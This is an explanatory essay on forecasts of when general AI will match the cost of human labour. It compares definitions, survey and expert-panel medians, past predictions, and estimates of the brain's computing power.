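# When general AI will cost no more than human labour: the forecasts and why they differ

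## What it means for AI to match human labour on cost

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Some writers limit the term to work a person can do at a computer. Many forecasts of its arrival also require that the AI do the work for no more than a human worker costs. Forecasts of when this will happen range from a few years to several decades away, and ten to twenty years is a recurring answer. Much of the spread reflects disagreement about computing power, prices and reliability, but part of it arises because forecasters use the same name for different events.

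### Basic terms

A company trains an AI model by having computers process huge quantities of text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Running the finished model on a task is called inference. The company pays for training once and can spread that cost over every later use, but each use adds a new inference cost. Comparisons with an hourly wage therefore depend mainly on the cost of inference, plus a share of the training cost.

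Engineers count computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that models national computing power, treats the two as a stock and a flow. The distinction matters for forecasts because training a model takes a total number of FLOP, whereas doing a worker's job takes a certain number of FLOP/s for as long as the work lasts.

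Forecasters count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because the numbers are so large. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to the expert assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 3,000 years for such a run, so companies use many thousands of chips at once.

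Most forecasts are medians. For a single forecaster, the median is the year by which that person gives the event a 50% chance. For a group, it is usually the middle answer, with half the members naming an earlier year and half a later one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

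A median forecast can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The experts' median year for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thinks that is 80% likely, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

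### Capability, parity and deployment

The "arrival" of general AI can refer to any of three dates. The capability date is when AI can first do the work at any price. The parity date is when AI can first do the work for no more than human labour costs. The date of wide deployment is when employers across the economy use it.

The essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* contrasts two human-level AIs with the same abilities: one that costs $1,000 an hour and is a laboratory curiosity, and one that costs $1 an hour and would be profoundly transformative. The time between them depends on how fast running costs fall. The essay combines 2023 estimates of hardware and software progress to get a tenfold fall every two years. At that rate, a machine that starts at $1,000 an hour reaches $40, roughly what an American worker costs, in a little under three years, and one that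 starts at $100,000 an hour takes almost seven. If the first AI able to do the work costs $30 an hour, the capability date and the parity date coincide. A forecaster who gives only a capability date leaves open both the starting price and the rate of decline.

Deployment can lag much further behind. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, gives the examples of electricity, aeroplanes and computers, which each took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Another example, from the essay on the laboratory and the field, is that many industries still relied on fax machines in 2023. Which date matters depends on the question. A few copies of a very expensive system might be enough to design a weapon, while large changes to the whole economy would require many millions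 of copies, probably with robot bodies.

### The cost of an accepted hour

Human labour is measured here by the loaded wage, which is what an employer pays for an hour of work, including benefits and overheads. In June 2026 private employers in the United States paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in wages and benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Benefits made up 30% of that, so the wage alone is well below what an employer pays. The $46.89 also excludes overheads such as office space, equipment and management.

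Labour costs vary widely between workers. In March 2024, an hour of civilian work cost employers $34.91 at the median wage, $17.64 at the 10th percentile of wages and $88.96 at the 90th (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). An AI that costs $50 an hour would be cheaper than many well-paid professionals but more expensive than most waiters. AI will therefore reach cost parity in different occupations at different times, and a parity date for general AI is the date by which it has reached parity in nearly all of them. The examples below hold wages fixed, although wages may change once AI competes for the work.

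On the AI side, the price of computing is only part of the bill. Some attempts fail, and somebody has to find out which. The basic formula is:

**cost per accepted hour = (computing cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) / chance of success**

An attempt is one try at work that would take a person an hour, and the hour counts as accepted once a checker has passed the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. The employer pays for every attempt, so the average spending on attempts per accepted hour is the cost of one attempt divided by p.

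Suppose an attempt costs $6 in computing and $4 in checking, and the loaded wage is $40 an hour. At a 50% chance of success, the employer needs two attempts on average and pays $20 per accepted hour, half the cost of the worker. At 20%, the employer needs five attempts on average and pays $50, so the worker costs less. The break-even success rate is 25%, which is $10 divided by $40.

Cheaper computing can lower the cost of AI work only so far, because the work must still be checked. If computing were free, checking would still cost $20 per accepted hour for the system with a 20% chance of success. Below a 10% chance, checking alone would cost more than the worker. A forecast based only on the price of computing leaves out the cost of checking.

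*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses one version of this formula. It divides the computing cost of an attempt by its chance of success and compares the result with the cost of hiring an expert. If a model never succeeds at a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite, however cheap each attempt is. The paper leaves out the cost of checking answers, which is reasonable for benchmark questions with known answers but much less so for ordinary work.

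Patwardhan and colleagues include the cost of checking the AI's work, which removes most of its cost advantage. On 220 tasks drawn from professional work, a human expert took 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Having another expert review an AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. The computing for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, cost less than a dollar per task, 474 times less than the expert. But graders preferred its work to the expert's in only 39% of cases. Dividing the combined cost of about $87 by 0.39 gives roughly $222 per success, which makes GPT-5 only 1.6 times cheaper than the expert. GPT-4o, an older model with a success rate of 12.5%, cost about $690 per success, nearly twice as much as the expert. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares such results with OpenAI's claim, when it announced the same test, that frontier models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper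 than experts.

In practice an employer can give the AI one attempt and have a person do the job if it fails, a procedure that Patwardhan and colleagues also cost. With the round numbers above, the employer spends $10 on the attempt and another $40 if it fails, which averages $30 at a 50% chance of success and $42 at 20%. The break-even point is again 25%, because under either procedure the AI saves money only if the chance of success times $40 is more than $10. The choice of procedure therefore changes how much an employer saves or loses, but not the parity date.

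The formula has several weaknesses. Patwardhan and colleagues charge the AI for review but not the human expert, although employers often review human work too, so the AI looks more expensive than it is. They also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes the AI look cheaper. Using a single probability of success is another simplification, because success rates fall as tasks get longer.

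### How forecasters word the event

The most widely cited definitions come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about tasks ("high-level machine intelligence") and others about occupations ("full automation of labour"). That year the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) held an essay contest on the probability of AGI by 2043. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) defined AGI for the contest. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), turned that definition into an hourly price, under the name "transformative AGI".

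Other definitions leave out manual work, and LEAP's is the most detailed of these. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) applies one short definition to forecasts from fifteen people and organisations, though FutureSearch acknowledges that it fits some of them only loosely. METR, which measures what AI models can do, has used a definition that does not include price.

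| Definition | Work covered | Quality | Cost limit | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, except where being human is itself an advantage | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | The machines are feasible |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, with the same exception | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | The machines could be built |
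| Contest's AGI | Nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks | No separate standard | Roughly human cost or less | AI can learn the work quickly and affordably |
| Transformative AGI | As in the contest, with manual work explicitly included | Human level | $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of training | The systems are in use at scale |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Inference at up to five times the cost of human labour | The system is on the market |
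| FutureSearch's definition | Most purely cognitive labour | Better and faster than humans | Cheaper than humans | The work is automatable |
| METR's definition | The vast majority of non-physical work, including projects that last months | Expert level | None | AI automates the work |

The cost limits differ more than they seem to. LEAP's definition allows an AI that replaces a worker paid $40 an hour to cost $200 an hour. If running costs fell tenfold every two years, that AI would match the worker's cost about 17 months later. If they fell half as fast, it would take almost three years. LEAP's limit also covers only inference, so the cost of checking the AI's work could delay parity further.

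Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their threshold of $25 an hour to be generous. They set it above the 90th percentile of human labour income, partly so that their case would not depend on a technicality about price, and partly because twenty years of growth might make such earnings common. But the threshold is strict by American standards. It is just below the $25.20 that a US private employer paid for an hour of part-time work in June 2026, and about half the cost of an average private-sector hour. An AI that cost $35 an hour would be cheaper than the average American worker but would still exceed the threshold.

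The forecasts differ more over what must exist on the date in question. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their questions concern a parity date. The contest's wording also suggests feasibility, since it refers to AI that "can" be trained for the work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders nonetheless took it to mean systems already deployed at scale by 2043. They reasoned that the contest was ultimately about existential risk, and that the relevant dangers come from AI doing ordinary work in bulk. That reading has some basis in the announcement, which names existential risk as the real concern, but it turns a question about parity into one about deployment. They put the probability at 0.4%, while the contest's judges gave roughly 10% to 45%, and their reading may explain part of the difference. LEAP's question adds a different delay, because it is settled when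 more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, and the panel may take time to agree.

Survey respondents can give inconsistent answers even when questions are worded exactly. High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour describe nearly the same thing, yet respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey placed the second 69 years after the first. Grace and colleagues suspect that framing explains at least part of the gap.

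### Three hard cases

If an AI could do everything a person can, including manual work, but cost $1,000 an hour, the capability date would have passed and the AI would meet METR's definition. It would be too expensive to meet the others, including LEAP's, which allows up to five times the human cost, or about $445 an hour even at the 90th percentile of American labour costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly state explicitly that machines as intelligent as people that advise governments and write well-cited papers would not count if they needed outsized computing resources to run.

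The machine's price per hour is comparable with a wage only when the hour measures work done. If the machine does thirty hours of human work in one clock hour, it costs about $33 per hour of human work, which is less than the average American worker costs.

A cheap AI that fails at a tenth of tasks may be able to do every kind of task but fail one attempt in ten at random. If each attempt at an hour's work costs $10, an hour of accepted work costs $11.11 on average, well within every cost limit. Whether the AI also does the work "better" than people, as the survey definitions require, depends on how often people fail at the same tasks.

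The result changes if nobody checks the tool's work. The employer then pays $6 an hour instead of $40, saving $34, but one hour of work in ten contains an undetected error. For such cases, Lijo calculates how much an undetected error would have to cost for the tool to stop saving money. Here that amount is $34 divided by 0.1, or $340, if the human worker would have made no such errors. Many mistakes in a slide deck cost less than that to fix, but many mistakes in a drug dose cost far more.

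The other machine reliably does nine in ten kinds of task and never succeeds at the rest. Its cost for those remaining tasks is infinite, so it falls short of high-level machine intelligence. It probably also falls short of full automation of labour, since a single impossible task can be enough to keep a person in the job. It could just meet LEAP's definition if its quality is high enough and the tasks it can't do make up no more than a tenth of any occupation. Whether nine tenths counts as "nearly all" under the contest's wording is a matter of judgement.

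The definitions differ most clearly over an AI that does all office work below human cost but no manual work. It would meet the LEAP, FutureSearch and METR definitions if its work were good enough. It would not meet the survey definitions, which cover every task and occupation; Grace and colleagues asked specifically about surgeons and truck drivers. It would also not meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition, which separately requires cheap, capable robots.

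| Definition | Everything, at $1,000 an hour | Cheap, but never manages a tenth of tasks | All office work, no manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | No | No | No |
| Full automation of labour | No | Probably not | No |
| Contest's AGI | No | Arguable | Probably not |
| Transformative AGI | No | Arguable, and only once in wide use | No |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Yes, if no occupation loses more than a tenth | Yes |
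| FutureSearch's definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR's definition | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Even an AI that met the office-work definitions could leave some office workers' jobs partly undone. Patwardhan and colleagues class an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital, so up to 40% of a "digital" job may involve work away from the computer. An AI could do all the digital tasks for less than a human would cost, and the employer would still need someone for the rest.

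## What surveys and expert panels predict, and how past predictions fared

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The answers are therefore forecasts of cost parity.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

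In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues report that the 1,714 who answered the question about tasks gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who answered the question about occupations gave much later dates, 2037 for a 10% chance and 2116 for a 50% chance.

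AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 as the year by which tasks have a 50% chance of being automated, and 2098 for occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | Years ahead | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
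|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

The date for tasks came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and the average date for these came forward by only one year. Respondents already expected most of the milestones within a decade, so those dates could not have come forward by much. Still, the contrast suggests that part of the thirteen-year shift came from a change in respondents' general outlook on AI.

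These are the views of people who publish research, a narrower group than the people who build the most advanced systems. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% answered. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. In 2023, response rates were similar across most of the groups that Grace and colleagues compared, which is some reassurance that the people who answered resembled those invited. They also caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no special skill at forecasting.

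A survey's forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves involve judgement calls. Suppose five researchers give the chance of general AI by 2045 as 75%, 75%, 50%, 2% and 2%. The median of the years in which each researcher's curve reaches 50% is 2045. The average of the five probabilities is only 41%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% some years later. Neither method is wrong, but a few firm sceptics affect the average more than the median.

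Changing the question's format has a larger effect. In 2023 half the respondents gave the year by which they thought the machines had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that the machines would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's 50% date for tasks was 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's was 2057, 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts used both formats in each round, so the movement towards earlier dates is more trustworthy than any one date.

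### Why tasks and occupations get such different dates

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. In every round, respondents predicted that machines would be able to do all occupations at least 56 years after they could do all tasks. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the occupations question sets a slightly lower bar, because it requires only that machines "could be built" for each job, and each job could have a different machine.

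Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they describe two differences in how they asked the questions. One is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Someone who feared a war or a long ban on AI research could therefore give a later date for occupations without being inconsistent. But this would explain a gap of this size only if respondents thought such a disruption fairly likely.

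The other difference is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. They were therefore thinking about the hardest job they could name, while those answering about "every task" may have pictured more typical work. If this explains the gap, the later date is not simply a mistake, because general AI has to do nearly all work and a forecast should give weight to the hardest parts.

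People may also read "full automation of labour" as a statement about what employers will have done, though the survey's wording rules this out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can misread the question, some respondents probably did too.

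Still, the two answers do not describe a consistent future. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people and then leave some jobs untouched for generations. Machines that can do every task can also do AI research and design robots, which should speed up the automation of the remaining jobs. He suspects that respondents did not think very hard about what the world would look like after the first of their two dates.

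A third estimate gives some support to the earlier answer. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years to human-level performance, or 2042. But this estimate covers one area at a time, assumes a constant rate of progress, and doesn't include price. The surveys therefore show that researchers are moving towards earlier dates, but not that they have a settled view on when parity will come.

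### The LEAP panel

The LEAP panel's question concerns only non-physical work. In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

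These dates would be later without the condition. The unconditional chances are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An unconditional 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional scale (0.5 divided by 0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because the published figures are medians of separate answers, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

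Because the panel's own agreement settles the question, panellists also had to predict one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. Such a delay is plausible, since researchers already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, using a definition that mentions a wide range of intellectual tasks but no price. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the researchers in it disagreed widely despite being given the same definition.

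Questions about future agreement are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier LEAP report, and the post that announced it, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how the report handled such a question.

Even after allowing for the condition and the delay in agreement, the panel's date is surprisingly late. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require robots and allows the system to cost more than a person, so AGI should arrive before machines that do every task more cheaply than people. Yet LEAP's experts gave 2050 in the spring of 2026, while the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 2042 for the harder target. Differences between the two groups probably explain some of this discrepancy.

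### Much earlier dates on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts and build up a track record. In early July 2026, its estimate for when AI will be able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers was 11 April 2028 (*In what year will there be High Level Machine Intelligence*).

That is 22 years before the LEAP experts' median, and differences in definition cannot explain the gap. The Metaculus question is a harder test than LEAP's on both coverage and price, yet its forecasters expect AI to pass it sooner. LEAP's requirement that the panel agree could add some years, but hardly two decades.

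The more likely explanation is that different people answer. The essay *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* objects to counting the site's forecasts as expert opinion, since its forecasters need no expertise in AI. People who follow AI closely and expect rapid progress may also be more inclined to answer such a question. But Metaculus forecasters can update their answers at any time, whereas those in the newest AI Impacts survey were already more than eighteen months old when it came out. The median forecast on the site's question about AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

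A good record on other subjects does not settle which group to believe. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That advantage is large, but it covers less than a year, so it is weak evidence about who can judge a date two decades away.

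### Earlier predictions of general AI

The best-known failed prediction is from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 they were still far from able to, at any price. Simon's date was for capability alone, and he treated cost separately. He expected that even with such machines, people would keep an economic advantage in some work, such as jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings.

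Predictions of about twenty years, like Simon's, are common. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made over several decades by experts and others. More than a third predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and the predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. Forecasters may favour twenty years because it is near enough to interest people and far enough away that few will check. The collection may also exaggerate the pattern, since people who expect AI in a century have less reason to publish a date.

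Several current forecasts are close to twenty years. The December 2024 survey put parity for all tasks 18 years ahead, and LEAP's conditional medians are 21 and 24 years ahead. Between 2016 and 2024, the AI Impacts date for tasks moved 19 years earlier, and the remaining wait fell from 45 years to 18. If forecasters were only repeating "twenty years" out of habit, the date would instead have moved about a year later with each passing year. Armstrong and Sotala's finding is a good reason to distrust a forecast of "twenty years" on its own, but it doesn't explain a series of forecasts that began at 45 years.

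Other surveys from the late 2010s also gave dates well over twenty years away. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists medians of 2068 from a 2018 survey and 2060 from a 2019 one. But in a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had found even odds by 2040 to 2050, a range that includes the newest AI Impacts date of 2042. Müller and Bostrom's sample included attendees of conferences on general AI, who may have been more optimistic than the field as a whole. Expert dates have moved in both directions, and some of the movement may come from changes in who answered.

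### How recent forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042, but the AI Impacts surveys also ask about narrower milestones, and AI has reached some of these much earlier than respondents predicted. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents in 2023 thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years, or until 2050, to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents in December 2024 put the second milestone later, in about 2054.

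AI reached this milestone in November 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof came three years after the 2023 forecast and about 24 years earlier than it predicted.

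The researchers also got the order of the milestones wrong. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for solving such a problem was 2050, three years after the date for machines that could do every task. A year later, the dates were about 2054 and 2042. Many respondents evidently thought a Millennium problem was harder than all ordinary human work, yet AI solved one while it still couldn't do many ordinary jobs. The early solution is therefore weaker evidence that general AI is also 24 years closer than researchers thought. It may have come early because mathematics suits current AI unusually well, in which case it is less useful for predicting when AI will be able to do nursing or plumbing.

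The writer Benjamin Todd, who took part in LEAP, made a broader check by comparing about eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. Some of the forecasts are of scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

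| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
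| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores on the two tests than most forecasters did, so the typical forecast missed by more than the table shows. Todd attributes the misses partly to doubt about whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also cites a mistake about how scores rise. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two-point gain after reaching 4% will predict far too low a score.

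The forecasts that came closest were those that predicted fast progress. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Overall, progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. However, *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

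Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several of them measure the same underlying improvement in AI models, so five misses in the same direction are not five independent pieces of evidence. One possible exception is Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

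In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel's experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours, at 80% success, by 2030. Its superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track. If he is right, the horizon will have doubled in about eight months. At that rate it would pass eight hours in the spring of 2027, about three years before the experts' date.

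### From benchmarks and revenue to parity dates

These misses are evidence about how fast AI is progressing at work that resembles the tests, so forecasters who underestimated that progress should move their dates for such work earlier. LEAP's panellists have raised their ratings of AI's impact, though not by much. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panellists may be slow to learn from their errors, or they may think that better test scores change the economy less than one would expect. AI has had no large effect on GDP so far, which fits the second explanation but would also fit a world in which cheap general AI was only a few years away.

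Todd's comparison covers only eighteen months, and the survey's date of 2042 is sixteen years away, so extending the record that far is risky. Progress on the tests could continue at full speed without changing the parity date if that date depends on something the tests do not measure, such as robots that can wire a house. Past forecasts that were too early, like Simon's, concerned all human work, while those that were too late mostly concerned narrow tests with answers that are easy to check. A parity date for general AI also concerns all human work, but the evidence now available comes mainly from forecasts about narrow tests.

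Revenue is more relevant, because it indicates that customers find AI worth its price for some purposes. For scale, American private employers pay $100 billion for about 2.1 billion hours of work at the June 2026 average of $46.89 an hour, or a year's work from roughly a million full-time employees. The American private workforce is more than a hundred times larger. But revenue is a poor measure of how much human work AI is doing. A company that pays $1 for AI to do work that used to cost $40 adds only $1 to revenue, so AI could take over a great deal of work while revenue stayed modest. Revenue can also grow quickly while AI only helps employees who remain in their jobs.

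The test scores do not include cost. A model that solves 94% of FrontierMath gets the same score whether each answer costs ten cents or $1,000 to compute, and a time horizon of three hours does not show whether the AI's work costs less than a programmer's. Faster progress than expected brings forward the date when AI can do the work, but the date when it costs no more than human labour also depends on how much computation the work needs and what that computation costs.

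## How much computation it takes to do a person's work

Nobody has built general AI yet, so forecasters can't measure how much computation it needs and have to estimate it from something that already exists. Most have used the human brain, the only system known to be able to do all human work. If they can work out how many operations per second are enough to do what a brain does, they can multiply that by the price of computing and compare the result with a wage.

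Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, uses an analogy to explain estimates based on the brain. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge you know of is made of steel. If you work out how many bricks would do the job of that steel, you know how many are enough, but not the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer. You also need a design for the brick bridge, just as a computer as powerful as the brain needs the right software to do any work.

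### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known estimates of the computation needed to match the brain in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot-vision programs that did similar work. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges and movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, making ten million detections a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions a second.

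Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the equivalent of 3×10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

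Both steps of the calculation are open to doubt. Carlsmith points out that the retina anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting, as well as detecting edges and movement. The scaling factor from retina to brain ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Moravec's earlier estimate, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, used the number of neurons and came to 10^13.

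Moravec then made an early forecast of when such hardware would be as cheap as human labour. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody would use one for work that a person could do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, say when the computers serving as their brains cost about $1,000. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected this in the 2020s.

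The hardware arrived roughly on Moravec's schedule. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list a 2023 NVIDIA AI machine that cost $349,000 and could do 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s at its peak, or about $2,200 for each 10^14 FLOP/s. Moravec's $1,000 is about $1,900 in 2023 money. The match is approximate, because a FLOP is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions and programs rarely run a chip at its peak.

Measured against a wage, the hardware became cheap enough even earlier. NVIDIA's 2017 model cost $183,000 in 2023 money and could do 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's estimate for a human brain. If it ran for 2,000 hours a year for five years, the equivalent of one brain would cost less than $2 an hour before electricity. Yet no software in 2017 could do a person's job on such a machine. Moravec had not expected the hardware and software to arrive together. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that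 computers of this power would start to rival human intelligence in 2050.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith made a much more thorough estimate for Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method is to ask how much computation would reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. A brain cell, or neuron, signals by firing an electrical pulse called a spike, which reaches other neurons through connections called synapses. The calculation runs as follows:

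1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. About 10^13 to 10^15 spikes therefore arrive at synapses every second.
2. Simple models of what a spike does to the receiving neuron need about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
3. Each of the brain's 10^11 neurons also has to "decide" whether to fire. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, this again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

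Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same range. The brain also uses signals other than spikes, such as chemical ones, but he expects these to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

He compares the range with estimates from other methods. Scaling up from programs that recognise images gives 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, though he gives this little weight because those networks may use far more computation than the task needs. He also calculates a limit from the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit, which implies that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7×10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This is not a strict ceiling on what a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain need not work by anything like FLOPs.

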